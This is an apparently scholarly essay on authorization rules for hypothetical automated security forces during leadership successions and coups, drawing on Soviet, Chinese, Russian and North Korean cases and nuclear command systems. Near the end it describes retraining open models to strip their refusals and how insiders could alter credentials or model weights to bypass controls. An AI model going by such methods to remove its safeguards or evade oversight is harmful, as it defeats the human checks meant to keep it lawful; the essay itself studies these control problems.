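Keeping the members' devices in separate buildings would prevent one squad from seizing them all at a meeting. A twelve-hour waiting period for orders against members would give the victims time to object, but it would also give a guilty member time to escape. Each member could have a second PIN that appears to approve an order but secretly marks the approval as forced. Captors would probably suspect this and hold the member until the machines acted. A member could also use the second PIN to cheat his allies, by promising them his vote in person and secretly withdrawing it.

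If the undecided member joined the security minister, the committee would split three against three, and whoever filled the empty seat would cast the deciding vote. The two sides would then also fight over who could appoint the seventh member. If the appointment needed four votes from the committee, it would be deadlocked too. If a larger body made the appointment, the committee would have to get that body into a guarded capital without being able to agree on any order to the guards.

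Designers might end a deadlock by requiring fewer approvals after a few days. Lowering the requirement to three would be dangerous if each side had at least three members, because both sides would meet it at the same moment and could order the machines to arrest each other. Giving the longest-serving member a casting vote would avoid this, but everybody would know in advance whose death or arrest could change the outcome. Sending disputes to a larger body seems the best of these options, and the Soviet leadership did this in 1957.

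### The Presidium against the Central Committee in June 1957

When the Presidium met on 18 June 1957, seven of its eleven full members, including Malenkov and the former foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov, wanted to remove Khrushchev. Central Committee members who reached Moscow early went to the Kremlin and demanded that the Presidium hear them. The Central Committee met on 22 June and overruled the Presidium.

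Under a simple majority rule, an automated force bound to the Presidium would have needed approval from six members, and Khrushchev's opponents had seven. They could have used it to confine him on the first day, turn Central Committee members away from the Kremlin and close the airfields. The Central Committee would probably never have met, although the party's rules gave it the right to decide.

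A threshold of eight, just over two-thirds, would have changed this. Khrushchev and his three supporters among the eleven full members could have blocked any order. Neither side could then have used the force, and the outcome would have depended on people who were not full members. One of them was Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, who was only a candidate member of the Presidium and had no vote. He would have mattered far less if machines had done the army's work and answered only to full members.

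Binding the force to the Central Committee instead would have respected the party's formal hierarchy. But the committee had more than 130 full members, scattered across the Soviet Union, and could not have approved an order to close a gate that night. Designers could have let the Presidium give routine orders but allowed only the Central Committee to order arrests of Presidium members. Khrushchev's opponents would then have looked for a routine order that had the same effect, such as closing the airports because of bad weather.

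The aftermath partly fits the coalition model. Khrushchev made Zhukov a full member of the Presidium in June and dismissed him in October. Zhukov had shown that he could save a leader, so he might also be able to remove one, and Khrushchev had made him no binding promise. But Khrushchev moved more slowly against some of those who had voted to remove him. Bulganin remained premier until 1958, and Kliment Voroshilov remained the formal head of state until 1960. The model doesn't explain this delay, because it assumes that winners remove colleagues they no longer need as soon as they can.

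### Deng, the standing committee and martial law in 1989

In May 1989, as protesters filled Tiananmen Square, China's Politburo Standing Committee had five members. Deng Xiaoping chaired the military commission but was not on the committee. According to Torigian's *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (2026), at a meeting in his home on 17 May, Deng decided to impose martial law, which a majority of the committee thought was a terrible idea.

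Sources disagree about how the committee divided. *The Tiananmen Papers*, a 2001 collection of what its compiler said were leaked party documents, reports two members in favour, two against and one abstention. Scholars have disputed the documents' authenticity ever since. Zhao Ziyang, then the party leader, says in his memoir *Prisoner of the State* that the committee never formally voted.

In none of these accounts did Deng have the three approvals that a three-of-five rule would have required. If the two-two-one count is right, Qiao Shi, who abstained, would have decided whether an automated army moved. Deng might well have persuaded him. Zhao opposed martial law and refused to enforce it, but Torigian reports that Zhao accepted Deng's decision as legitimate and even said it was "better to have a decision". Party members of that generation saw Deng as the party's core leader, and rejecting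 him seemed to them close to rejecting the party.

This makes it hard to infer how the members would have used a veto from their opinions. Somebody who thinks a policy is terrible may still approve it if he believes the leader has the right to decide. But a formal rule requiring the members' approval might also have strengthened the doubters. Zhao could disapprove and step aside because the army did not need his approval. If his approval had been one of those required, stepping aside would have counted against the order, and Deng would have had to argue with him, replace him or find another vote.

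Some officers seem to have thought that a rule of this kind already existed. Torigian cites a statement that Yang Shangkun, the military commission's secretary-general, made on 24 May, six days after the army had begun to pass on the martial law order. Yang said some people in the army believed an order was legitimate only if Deng, Zhao and Yang himself had all signed it. Under this three-of-three rule, Zhao alone could have blocked the operation.

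### What General Xu refused to do

The best-documented refusal of 1989 came from a commander, Major General Xu Qinxian, rather than a member of the leadership. Xu led the 38th Group Army, an elite force based near Beijing. A video of his secret trial appeared online in 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the hearing to 17 March 1990, and Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), an English transcript, gives the charges and Xu's answers.

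Xu was in a Beijing hospital with kidney stones when his superiors called him to the regional headquarters on 18 May. They told him to send 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital by 20 May. He asked what the "other weapons" in the order were, and they said heavy machine guns. He replied that this was a mass political movement and should be handled mainly by political methods. He said the police and the paramilitary Armed Police should be enough, and that if the leadership had to use the army, it could keep the troops in the suburbs as a deterrent. He also proposed that the Politburo, the government and the military commission meet to discuss the matter, and said the National People's Congress could do so too.

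The prosecution said he had gone further. A senior officer testified that Xu had said it was inappropriate to issue such an order in the party's name and that it should come from the state. Xu denied this in court. Torigian suspects he did bring up the Congress but did not dispute the party's command of the army. Xu had reason to play down what he had said, and the prosecutors had reason to exaggerate it, because the leadership had feared the Congress might slip out of party control.

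His views on the form of the order are just as uncertain. In an internal speech, the political commissar Liu Yazhou said that Xu refused because Zhao had not signed the order. At his trial, Xu said only that a written order would have been better because he had a poor memory and a written order would help any later investigation. He accepted that written orders often followed spoken ones.

Xu telephoned the order to his army but said he was unwilling to take part himself. The next day his fellow officers persuaded him to lead the troops, according to Torigian, but Yang had decided the night before to remove him from command. The 38th Group Army set out without him, and on 20 May crowds stopped it from reaching the centre of the city. Xu received a five-year sentence and died in 2021, according to a New York Times article quoted in *More on the court-martial of General Xu Qinxian* (2025).

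Xu's refusal left the 38th Group Army without a commander for only a few hours. Other officers took his place, and the order remained in force. If the army had been fully automated, there would not have been even that delay, since the machines would have acted without anyone asking whether the Politburo had discussed the matter. A collective rule could build Xu's request into the system by preventing the machines from acting until enough leaders had approved. Those leaders, rather than the commander in the field, would then have the power to refuse.

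A committee member whose approval the machines require would still have only fragile power. Xu told his superiors that they could appoint him and could also dismiss him, and the same applies to the committee member. The member's opponents don't need to persuade him if they can remove him before the vote.

### China's military commission after the purges

China's Central Military Commission shows how quickly a ruling body can lose most of its members. In October 2022 it consisted of Xi Jinping and six senior officers. Purges over the next three years reduced it to Xi, Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli and Zhang Shengmin. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu, which left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin.

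That general, Zhang Shengmin, joined the Politburo at the October plenum, but ABC News still described him as the commission's only member besides Xi. No further appointment was publicly known by early December 2026.

The chairman responsibility system gives Xi the final decision, so the commission does not work by collective binding. If the army had consisted of machines that required approval from four of the commission's seven seats, every member would have had a veto by January 2026, because only four members remained. Xi could not have used those machines to arrest Zhang Youxia and Liu unless both men approved. He would have needed other forces, or new members appointed beforehand.

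If the machines had accepted orders from a majority of sitting members, Xi would have needed three votes out of four to arrest Zhang Youxia. He and Zhang Shengmin had only two. But if somebody had first suspended Liu from the list, only three members would have remained, and two votes would have been enough.

A fixed threshold would therefore have limited how many members Xi could purge before filling the empty seats. It would not have protected any particular officer for long if Xi could choose the replacements, since a leader who needs four approvals can get them from four people who owe him their careers.

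Some analysts think collective command was part of the quarrel. ISDP's *Command without Trust* (2026) points to articles in the army's newspaper that promoted "collective leadership", written by academics it links to Zhang Youxia, and interprets them as an indirect challenge to Xi. It also says that Zhang always appeared loyal in public and never clearly contradicted Xi in his official speeches. This is weak evidence of a struggle over how the commission should make decisions, and the official charges fit other explanations, including corruption.

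The vacancies extend below the commission. Xi promoted new generals to several important commands in 2026, but observers cited in CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) said in August that many other senior posts seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders. A collective rule for a regional force would have to specify whether acting commanders could vote. Letting them vote would allow whoever made temporary appointments to create a majority overnight, while excluding them might leave too few people eligible to approve anything.

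If Xi Jinping died before adding members to China's Central Military Commission, Zhang Shengmin would be its only remaining member. Acting alone, he could command machines that required approval from a majority of sitting members, but nobody could command machines that required four approvals.

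## What happens when the authority is missing or disputed

An automated force without valid orders still does something, even if it only stands at its posts with its sensors on. In the hypothetical succession, it might have no commander for hours or weeks because the leader's credential has expired, the registrar hasn't certified a new chairman, or the committee has split three against three. During that time, the force's default behavior determines who can move around the capital. The designers have to choose that behavior years earlier, without knowing which faction it will help.

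### Five possible defaults

The simplest default is for the machines to stop. Patrols return to their charging stations, checkpoints shut down, and people settle the contest among themselves. This helps whichever faction has armed men. If the security minister has two hundred human bodyguards and the premier has none, the minister will want to keep any valid order from reaching the machines. A stopped force is also useless against a foreign enemy, who might attack as soon as news of the leader's death got out. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, Russia's nuclear command system periodically slipped by accident into a "loss of regime" mode, a neutral position in which it could not send out commands.

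The machines could instead hold their positions, keeping the gates as they are and starting nothing new. That favours whoever is well placed when the leader dies. If the compound's gates were shut for the night at the time, the six survivors would be cut off from their supporters outside, and a member with friends among the staff inside would have an advantage. The designers would also have to decide whether holding a position includes defending it. If it does, the machines might fire without orders on a crowd pressing against the gate.

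If the force keeps following its last orders, the dead leader's final preferences stay in effect. Machines keep arresting the people on the list he signed the week he died, and his favourites keep their protection. This default is better against a foreign attack, because air defences keep shooting at intruders. But nobody can correct an order that has become absurd or dangerous. If the leader had closed the airspace over the capital, the air defences might shoot down a plane bringing Central Committee members to choose his successor.

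Under a list of deputies, if the chairman does not answer, authority passes to the vice-chairman, then to the defence minister, then to the chief of staff. This is the best default against a foreign attack, since someone can always give new orders. But it extends the crown-prince problem to every deputy on the list, and a plotter doesn't need to kill anyone. If the machines treat two hours of silence as absence, the defence minister can take command by cutting off the chairman's and vice-chairman's communications for two hours.

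Finally, the force could accept a caretaker with limited powers. For ten days he could run the air defences and renew existing orders, but not detain a committee member, change the register of office-holders or order machines to open fire in the capital. This arrangement favours the caretaker and anyone who benefits from delay. He would also be tempted to find an emergency that justifies wider powers. If the ten days pass without a new leader, the force needs another rule for whom to obey.

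Designers could reduce the danger from abroad by giving air defence and internal security different defaults, so that when the authority is missing or disputed, missiles still protect the border but arrests stop. A faction could then try to get the system to treat its rivals as foreign attackers.

When authority is disputed, two people may both send orders that pass every check. If the machines obey the latest order, the rivals will keep countermanding each other. If they obey the first, the faction that was ready before the leader's death wins. If they ignore both, anyone who can send one contradictory order can paralyse the force, which a faction with human troops may want to do.

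No state is known to have tested any of these defaults on an automated police force. The closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons, whose designers have long had to plan for orders that never arrive or come from the wrong person.

### The Soviet nuclear briefcases

Soviet engineers built a portable terminal, code-named Cheget, into a briefcase that went everywhere with the country's leader. Its holder used it to confer with the other leaders and to send authorization for a nuclear strike to the General Staff, which would issue the launch order. The briefcase itself could not fire a missile. By 1991 the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a Cheget, all part of a wider command network called Kazbek.

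Officers looked after and operated the terminals. Russia still uses the system. Russian Life's *Who Guards Russia's Nuclear Button?* (2025), which summarises a Dossier Center investigation, reports that the system's designers never expected a senior official to operate a Cheget alone. At least two officers accompany each official, one with the main briefcase and one with a spare. The president gives the primary authorization, and the other two terminals must confirm it.

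In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to remove President Mikhail Gorbachev, who was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates testimony that prosecutors Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov collected from the officers responsible for his terminal. Nine officers had come with Gorbachev and worked in 24-hour watches of three, in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from his house. They took orders only from the president, but the KGB guarded the grounds and controlled who came in and out.

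At 4.32 p.m. on 18 August, the equipment in the guesthouse signalled that all its lines were down, and the television went blank. The officers still had a radio telephone to a nearby government exchange, where staff told them there had been "a breakdown". At about 4.40 a KGB general fetched the senior officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, to see General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces and one of the plotters. Varennikov told him that the lines were supposed to be down and would stay down for 24 hours, and that the president knew all about it. After five o'clock the exchange stopped answering too. When Kirillov questioned the general in charge of the leaders' bodyguards, the general told him, "It's none of your business, keep on working."

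Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who headed the General Staff division in Moscow that connected the president to the nuclear forces, learned of the fault after five o'clock. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, he asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. At 7.45 the next morning, a duty officer told him that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. By then Boldyrev had heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee had taken power, which gave him reason to doubt that explanation.

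The relief watch knew even less, because its officers were staying at a military holiday centre without radio or television. When they turned up for duty on 19 August, they did not know anything had happened. A border guard colonel refused to let them in and gave them a transistor radio, on which they heard that Gorbachev was too ill to continue as president. They had thought he was well and expected him to fly to Moscow that day. The colonel kept them waiting for more than an hour, then sent them back.

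At 8.30 that morning, Boldyrev's superior ordered him to bring the president's terminal and its crew back to Moscow. Boldyrev replied that he couldn't reach them. The superior made a phone call and then gave him a number that worked, because a deputy chairman of the KGB had given permission. The duty crew left the dacha with the equipment by two in the afternoon. That evening they flew to Moscow on the president's plane with the terminal, its memory already erased, and handed it to the General Staff at the airport. Gorbachev had no link to the nuclear forces until he returned to Moscow in the early hours of 22 August, after the coup had failed.

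Gorbachev's legal successor was the vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, whom the Emergency Committee had named acting president. Tsypkin, citing the American analyst Bruce Blair, writes that Soviet rules reserved a spare Cheget for the vice-president if the president died or lost office. Only the military could activate it, and there is no evidence that they did. Tsypkin also reports that operators in Moscow deactivated the other two terminals once Gorbachev's had gone, and that nobody gave Yanayev access to the Kazbek network.

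### Could the generals have launched without Gorbachev?

Nobody tried to launch a missile during the coup, so the evidence about who could have launched one is mostly what insiders said later, and they disagreed. Boldyrev told the prosecutors that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole system. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission that supervised the Soviet defence industry, said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president's authorization. Stepankov concluded, as quoted by The Moscow Times, that "the supreme generals of the army and the KGB" had controlled the nuclear forces and that the briefcase had little real value.

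If Boldyrev was right, the Soviet system stopped by default, and a few men with access to a telephone line left the country unable to order a nuclear strike for three days. If Maslyukov and Stepankov were right, authority in effect passed to the generals, including the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who belonged to the Emergency Committee.

Both accounts may be partly true. Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet specialist in nuclear targeting, told American senators that the president, the defence minister and the chief of staff all had to authorize a nuclear strike, except in retaliation, when launching would be more automatic (*Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup*, Los Angeles Times). Boldyrev may have been describing the normal procedure and Maslyukov the exception for retaliation.

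*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a survey based on the few unclassified reports about the system, lists three conditions for retaliation without a direct order from the supreme commander. The equipment had to confirm that it had lost contact with him, sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and he had to have given permission in advance, probably during the crisis. Gorbachev was on holiday in peacetime, and none of these witnesses mentioned such permission, so by those rules the generals could not have retaliated either.

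The coup plotters may have been able to ignore the rules. The Moscow Times distinguishes codes that authorize a launch from codes that physically enable one, comparing them to legal ownership and possession. An unnamed Western analyst told the paper that most of the weapons could be enabled without authorization. Roald Sagdeyev, a former head of the Soviet space programme, gave a different account in the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991). He said the chief of staff could launch by combining the president's codes with the defence minister's, and thought the plotters had probably obtained both sets.

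The chief of staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes while Gorbachev was cut off, which made all three briefcases useless. His account is compatible with Tsypkin's report that operators deactivated the remaining terminals, but Moiseyev had a strong motive to present himself as having kept the arsenal safe. Tsypkin lists him among the coup's supporters. The Los Angeles Times also initially listed him as a supporter, then printed a correction saying his support had not been established. Gorbachev said Moiseyev had not supported the coup and appointed him defence minister after it ended.

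The best-supported conclusion is that cutting the line took Gorbachev out of the system. No source shows that the plotters gained a working way to launch in his place, and it isn't clear whether the General Staff could have answered a foreign attack that week.

### Was the weakness political?

Tsypkin concludes that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to take control of the strategic weapons. He calls the weakness "political, not technical", because the KGB could cut off the president and the army let it happen. The briefcase officers and their superiors in the General Staff accepted a gross violation of the chain of command because they had learned over decades to fear the secret police. Later Russian presidents seem to have drawn the same conclusion. As far as Tsypkin could tell, they left the nuclear command system unchanged but moved their bodyguards and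 telephones out of the main security service's control.

He is right that better cryptography would not have helped Gorbachev, whose terminal failed because the KGB controlled the cable and the gate. But the distinction between political and technical is less clear for Yanayev, the vice-president. Under the succession rules Tsypkin describes, a spare terminal was waiting for him, but officers chose not to activate it. Tsypkin explains their choice by the politics of that week. Yanayev's claim depended on a parliament that might reject it, and the speaker of the Supreme Soviet had refused to join the Emergency Committee. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was resisting openly. Yanayev's hands shook at a press conference, and he was drunk throughout the coup. Officers who gave him the terminal might have had to answer for it to Gorbachev or Yeltsin a few days later.

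An automated version of the same rule would have checked only whether the register listed Yanayev as acting president. If somebody had entered his name on the morning of 19 August, the spare terminal would have started working. Designers could have added a trained model to judge whether his claim was lawful, but the model might have accepted it, because he was the elected vice-president and state radio was reporting that the president was ill.

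Blair told the senators that the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force went further than delay and agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He also found it "unsettling" that so much had depended on the opinions of individual commanders. In the early 1980s, he said, Soviet engineers had designed a system that let the top leaders bypass the entire chain of command and fire unmanned missiles by remote control. The refusals that mattered in August 1991 therefore came from the few people left near the top, and full automation would have removed them too.

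Machines would have done better in some respects. The KGB could not have intimidated them, and a well-designed system would have raised an alarm at 4.32 p.m. instead of letting a colonel go home. It might have told all the other commanders at once that the president had disappeared from the network. But an alarm only helps if someone is willing to act on it. Kirillov knew within minutes that something was badly wrong, but he could do nothing about it because the telephones in the guesthouse were dead.

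The three-terminal rule also illustrates the trade-off between preventing seizure and avoiding paralysis. When all three leaders must approve, cutting off one blocks every normal launch, and Boldyrev said this happened. If any two had been enough, the plotters would have needed only Yazov and Moiseyev, but the sources conflict on whether Moiseyev would have agreed.

Yevgeny Shaposhnikov of the air force, one of the three commanders who had agreed to disobey, became defence minister after the coup. In February 1992 he testified about the army's part in it, and *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996) prints the transcript in English. A deputy asked whether regulations could let soldiers refuse criminal orders. Shaposhnikov said it was impossible to write such a rule, because everybody would interpret it as he liked and there would be no army. The new wording of the regulations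 made commanders responsible for the legality of their orders and required subordinates to carry them out. Shaposhnikov had just benefited from officers' willingness to disobey, but he would not write permission to disobey into the rules. Designers who wanted machines to act as he did in August 1991 would have to write the kind of rule he rejected.

### Yeltsin's surgery in 1996

Five years later, in September 1996, Russia carried out a planned transfer. President Yeltsin needed heart surgery and gave some of his powers to his prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin. The heads of the defence, police, border and security agencies, who normally answered to the president, were to settle with Chernomyrdin any question that needed a presidential decision. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yeltsin Memo Guides Russian Democracy Into New Waters* reported that Yeltsin kept the nuclear button and the power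 to issue decrees.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Cedes Some Power Before His Bypass Surgery*, Chernomyrdin was in an open power struggle with Alexander Lebed, the Kremlin's security chief, who wanted to succeed Yeltsin. Putting the armed agencies under one of the rivals, even during what was officially a holiday, was not politically neutral. The law was also unclear. The Independent reported considerable confusion about how a president should hand over power, and said the constitutional court had ruled that he could do it by decree or verbally. A gate controller could check a signed decree, but it would have no good way to check a spoken handover in a hospital room.

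Yeltsin handed over the rest of his powers on 5 November, just before the operation. He signed a short decree that brought into force a longer one, which his staff had kept ready for five weeks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Russia Runs Without Yeltsin*. Chernomyrdin could now do anything the president could, including launch a nuclear strike. In a statement quoted by RFE/RL (1996), Yeltsin promised that Russia would "not be without a leader for a minute". He took his powers back by decree the next morning, after 23 hours.

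An automated force could copy most of this with a certificate that the president signs in advance and activates at the last moment. If Yeltsin had not recovered, Chernomyrdin would by law have kept presidential powers for three months, until a new election. Even so, some observers told The Christian Science Monitor that he and Yeltsin's chief of staff might try to bend the constitution and postpone the vote, as caretakers are often tempted to do.

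The procedure for taking the powers back was weaker than the one for handing them over. On the day Yeltsin reclaimed his powers, RFE/RL reported that his surgeon said it might be at least a week before doctors could estimate how quickly and fully he would recover. No independent body seems to have certified that Yeltsin, at 65, was fit to command a nuclear arsenal the morning after a multiple bypass. Machines would have accepted his signature, as Chernomyrdin did. If Chernomyrdin had wanted to stay, he could have said that Yeltsin was confused or that aides had guided his hand, and someone would have had to choose between the two men. A certificate could avoid that dispute by ending the transfer automatically when the president signs, but the people around his hospital bed would then gain the power to end it.

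The transfer went smoothly partly because nobody had much to gain by disputing it. Yeltsin was alive, had chosen his stand-in and knew the date of the operation. A ruling party whose leader died suddenly would have none of these advantages, though it could adopt the limited September version in advance. The general secretary could sign a caretaker certificate, valid for a few days and giving no power over committee members, and renew it every month. He might well refuse, because his opponents could rally around even a limited stand-in.

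### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet planners also prepared for an American strike that would kill the whole leadership. Their answer was Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Its command rockets carried radio transmitters and would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and codes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews. The rockets provided a way to send the order if other communications were destroyed, but a person or a machine still had to decide to launch them.

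Sources disagree about whether a person or a machine would launch the Soviet command rockets. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the original plan was for the system, once a leader had activated it, to launch the rockets automatically unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The designers dropped this plan because they feared that nobody might be able to stop the process, and by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed the automatic version. Launching the rockets requires a human order from a main or reserve command centre.

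General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, gave a different account in a December 1992 interview, published in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. He said that light, radioactivity and pressure would together trigger the system, so nobody needed to push a button. Asked about earthquakes, he replied that the system was off and that people would switch it on only in a crisis. His account carries weight because he had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, but the published text is a summary from notes, not a transcript. In a third version, broadcast by KPBS (2009), the system would look for signs of a nuclear hit and try to contact the defence ministry. If nobody replied, it would give a junior officer in a bunker the power to launch.

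In all three accounts, a human had to decide either to switch the system on beforehand or to launch at the end, and silence from Moscow was not enough to trigger a launch. This mattered in August 1991, when the KGB disconnected a line and the supreme commander went silent. A system that treated silence alone as proof of his death would have created a serious risk of war.

Designers of an automated internal security force would have trouble finding a test for a coup as good as Perimeter's test for a nuclear attack. A nuclear explosion produces a flash, radiation, a pressure wave and a tremor, and a faction in the Kremlin could not easily fake them all. Even so, a RAND analysis treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war. A coup has no comparable physical signature. It may look like a committee meeting, a traffic jam or a president's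 back trouble, and the people carrying it out may control the cameras and microphones the force relies on to detect it.

### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea put such a default into law on 8 September 2022, when its parliament unanimously passed a law on the country's nuclear forces, according to IFANS's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons. It also provides that if an attack by hostile forces endangers his command and control, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an operation plan "decided in advance", in the translation used by the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

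"Automatically" here might refer to a machine or to officers with orders not to wait for permission. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, thought the wording might mean that a senior official could order strikes if Kim were killed. *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* reports other analysts' warnings that giving lower commanders launch authority during a crisis could increase the risk of a catastrophic miscalculation.

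The law has since gained constitutional backing. North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026 and published the text in November. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) lists stronger authority for Kim over the nuclear forces among the main changes, and *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) adds that the revision codifies command and control procedures. Han estimates that the country had 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026.

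The clause is meant to deter foreign enemies from killing Kim to prevent a nuclear strike, since killing him might cause one. It does much less to settle who would rule afterwards. It is triggered by an attack by hostile forces, so a fatal heart attack would not set it off. If Kim were shot, his colleagues would have to decide very quickly whether the killer worked for a foreign power, and a plotter would have a strong interest in what they decided. If the plan names an official to take over, that person would gain nuclear authority from an attack on Kim, which may be why Kim has not publicly named one.

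Yeltsin could announce his stand-in because a national election would choose the next president, and because foreign governments found the announcement reassuring. Kim's hold on power depends on nobody else looking like a possible ruler. Keeping the threat of retaliation credible abroad in his absence may therefore require a deputy he would not tolerate, unless he gives the task to a machine.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

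Stopping is usually a safe default for nuclear command systems, because missiles should almost always stay unused, and no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. An internal security force works all day, and many of its machines have no neutral position. If the doors of a detention block stay locked when orders stop arriving, somebody still has to feed the prisoners, but if the doors open, the leader's enemies go free. A checkpoint affects who reaches the meeting at which the party chooses its next leader, whether it lets everyone through or nobody.

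The plotters of August 1991 also had little use for nuclear weapons, because they wanted to govern Moscow and missiles could not clear a street or guard a television station. Officers who kept Yanayev away from a Cheget denied him a symbol of power but did not stop him from doing anything he needed to do that week. Refusing him tanks would have been much more serious. The nuclear custodians' caution is therefore poor evidence of what the guards of a force useful in a coup would do.

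The ordinary army had more difficulty during the same three days. At 6 a.m. on 19 August, Yazov told senior officers that Yanayev was acting president and put the armed forces on higher alert. Shaposhnikov testified that almost everyone who received the directive complied. The army moved about 5,000 troops and more than 350 tanks into Moscow. Yazov said he wanted no bloodshed, and the investigators found no order to fire on civilians, but three men died in an incident involving an armoured vehicle.

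Much of this followed from plans that the Communist Party and the government had approved earlier. General Konstantin Kobets, who led the defence ministry's inquiry, said that commanders who received the alert signal opened sealed packages and had to follow the orders inside. None of them knew the purpose of the alert. Their tanks carried ammunition because the plan required it. The soldiers behaved much as machines would, carrying out standing orders on a valid signal from a minister who was helping to overthrow the president.

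They behaved differently once they could see what was happening. The commander in Leningrad, General Viktor Samsonov, consulted the mayor and kept troops and equipment out of the city. In Moscow, crowds surrounded the tanks. Shaposhnikov told Yazov in private on 20 August that the army was doing something wrong, and the next morning members of the ministry's senior board urged him to withdraw the troops. Yazov agreed in principle. These witnesses testified six months later to a parliament that had resisted the coup, so they had good reason to stress their doubts. But the army did pull back without storming the parliament building, which was possible because commanders could reconsider an order that had been valid when they received it.

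Afterwards the armed forces stopped moving regiments on spoken instructions. Shaposhnikov said that any such movement now needed approval from the president and parliament, and documents signed by both the commander-in-chief and the chief of the General Staff. This works for a regiment that moves a few times a year. A force that stops cars, opens doors and follows suspects thousands of times a day cannot wait for two signatures each time, so it has to run mostly on standing instructions. It could go on enforcing a dead leader's policy for weeks before the public noticed he was gone.

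## Who can change the authorization rule

Survivors who want to stop an automated force from enforcing a dead leader's policy can either send it an order that passes the existing checks or change the checks. Changing them takes *root authority*, the power to alter the authorization rule, the register of office-holders or the credentials. Any force meant to last needs somebody with that power, because people lose keys, officials retire and engineers find bugs. The party's rules may reserve this power for the leader or the military commission, but clerks and technicians make the actual changes.

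### The people who maintain the machines

An enrolment office decides which public key belongs to which person, and a registrar records who holds each post. The engineers who write software updates could lower the number of approvals needed for an arrest from four to two by changing one number. A technician who opens a machine can replace the chip that stores the leader's public key, so that the machine rejects the leader's orders and accepts someone else's.

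Communications staff have a narrower power. They can't forge a signature, but they can isolate whoever holds the key, as the KGB did when it cut Gorbachev's lines. They can hold back a notice that revokes a stolen credential, so the thief's orders keep working. If an order needs four approvals, they can block it by failing to deliver one.

If the system relies on a trained model, insiders can also tamper with the model itself. A model's tendency to refuse unlawful orders lies in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone who can retrain the model can weaken that tendency. Cody Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, runs dozens of AI agents at home as a hobby. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols 2026), he describes retraining openly available Chinese models and removing the refusals that get in his way. He then retests the models because the procedure is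 imprecise.

Nichols acknowledges that nobody audits his results, and removing refusals from a hobbyist's agent is a much smaller matter than preparing a guard to take part in a coup. But his experience suggests that a guard trained to put the law above its orders would be only as dependable as the people with access to its weights. Nichols wants military certifying officials to test each altered model before a unit receives it and again whenever a commander retrains it. Anyone who changed a model would then need someone else's approval to use it.

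### Five approvals and one ministry

Suppose the force in the hypothetical compound will detain a committee member only if five of the seven members approve, and the interior ministry runs the enrolment office. The interior minister is on the committee, but no other member supports him. He tells the office that four of his colleagues need spare cards. A clerk registers a second public key under each of the four names and gives the minister the cards. He now has five valid credentials, and the machines will arrest any member he chooses. The list of members looks the same and his colleagues' own cards still work, so they have no reason to suspect anything.

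A threshold signature would not solve the problem if the ministry could replace the single public key stored in the machines.

A plotter can either get the approvals an order needs or recruit enough people to change the credentials, and needs only the smaller of the two groups. Here an order needs five approvals, but the minister and the clerk can together change the credentials, so requiring five approvals, or even six, protects the members no better than requiring two. The same comparison applies to software updates and chip replacements, and the members' protection depends on the easiest of these routes.

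To make the rule effective, the committee would have to require five approvals to enrol a credential, install an update, or change either of those requirements. Any three members could then block repairs as well as arrests. If three members died at once, the other four could not approve anything, including replacements. Nobody could command the force again unless its designers had provided a recovery procedure, which a plotter could also try to use. ICANN accepts this risk for the internet's root key by letting its staff drill open the officers' safe-deposit boxes.

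### Restraints on root authority and their costs

A state could put the enrolment office, the register and the software under separate organisations. The interior minister in the example could then record a false chairman but could not issue him a credential. The drawback is delay, since replacing a chairman's broken card might require two offices that dislike each other to cooperate, and either could stall during a succession. The separation may also fail if the heads of all three organisations owe their jobs to the same patron, because he can easily coordinate them.

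The machines could also refuse any update not signed by, say, three of five separate bodies. A plotter could then no longer install an update by bribing one engineer. But most of the signers could not check an update themselves, particularly a retrained model with billions of weights, so they would depend on a summary by the engineers they were supposed to restrain. Repairs would also take longer, so if a foreign enemy found a flaw that opened the compound's gates, the flaw would remain until a third body signed the fix. Any three bodies could also block an update until they got something in return.

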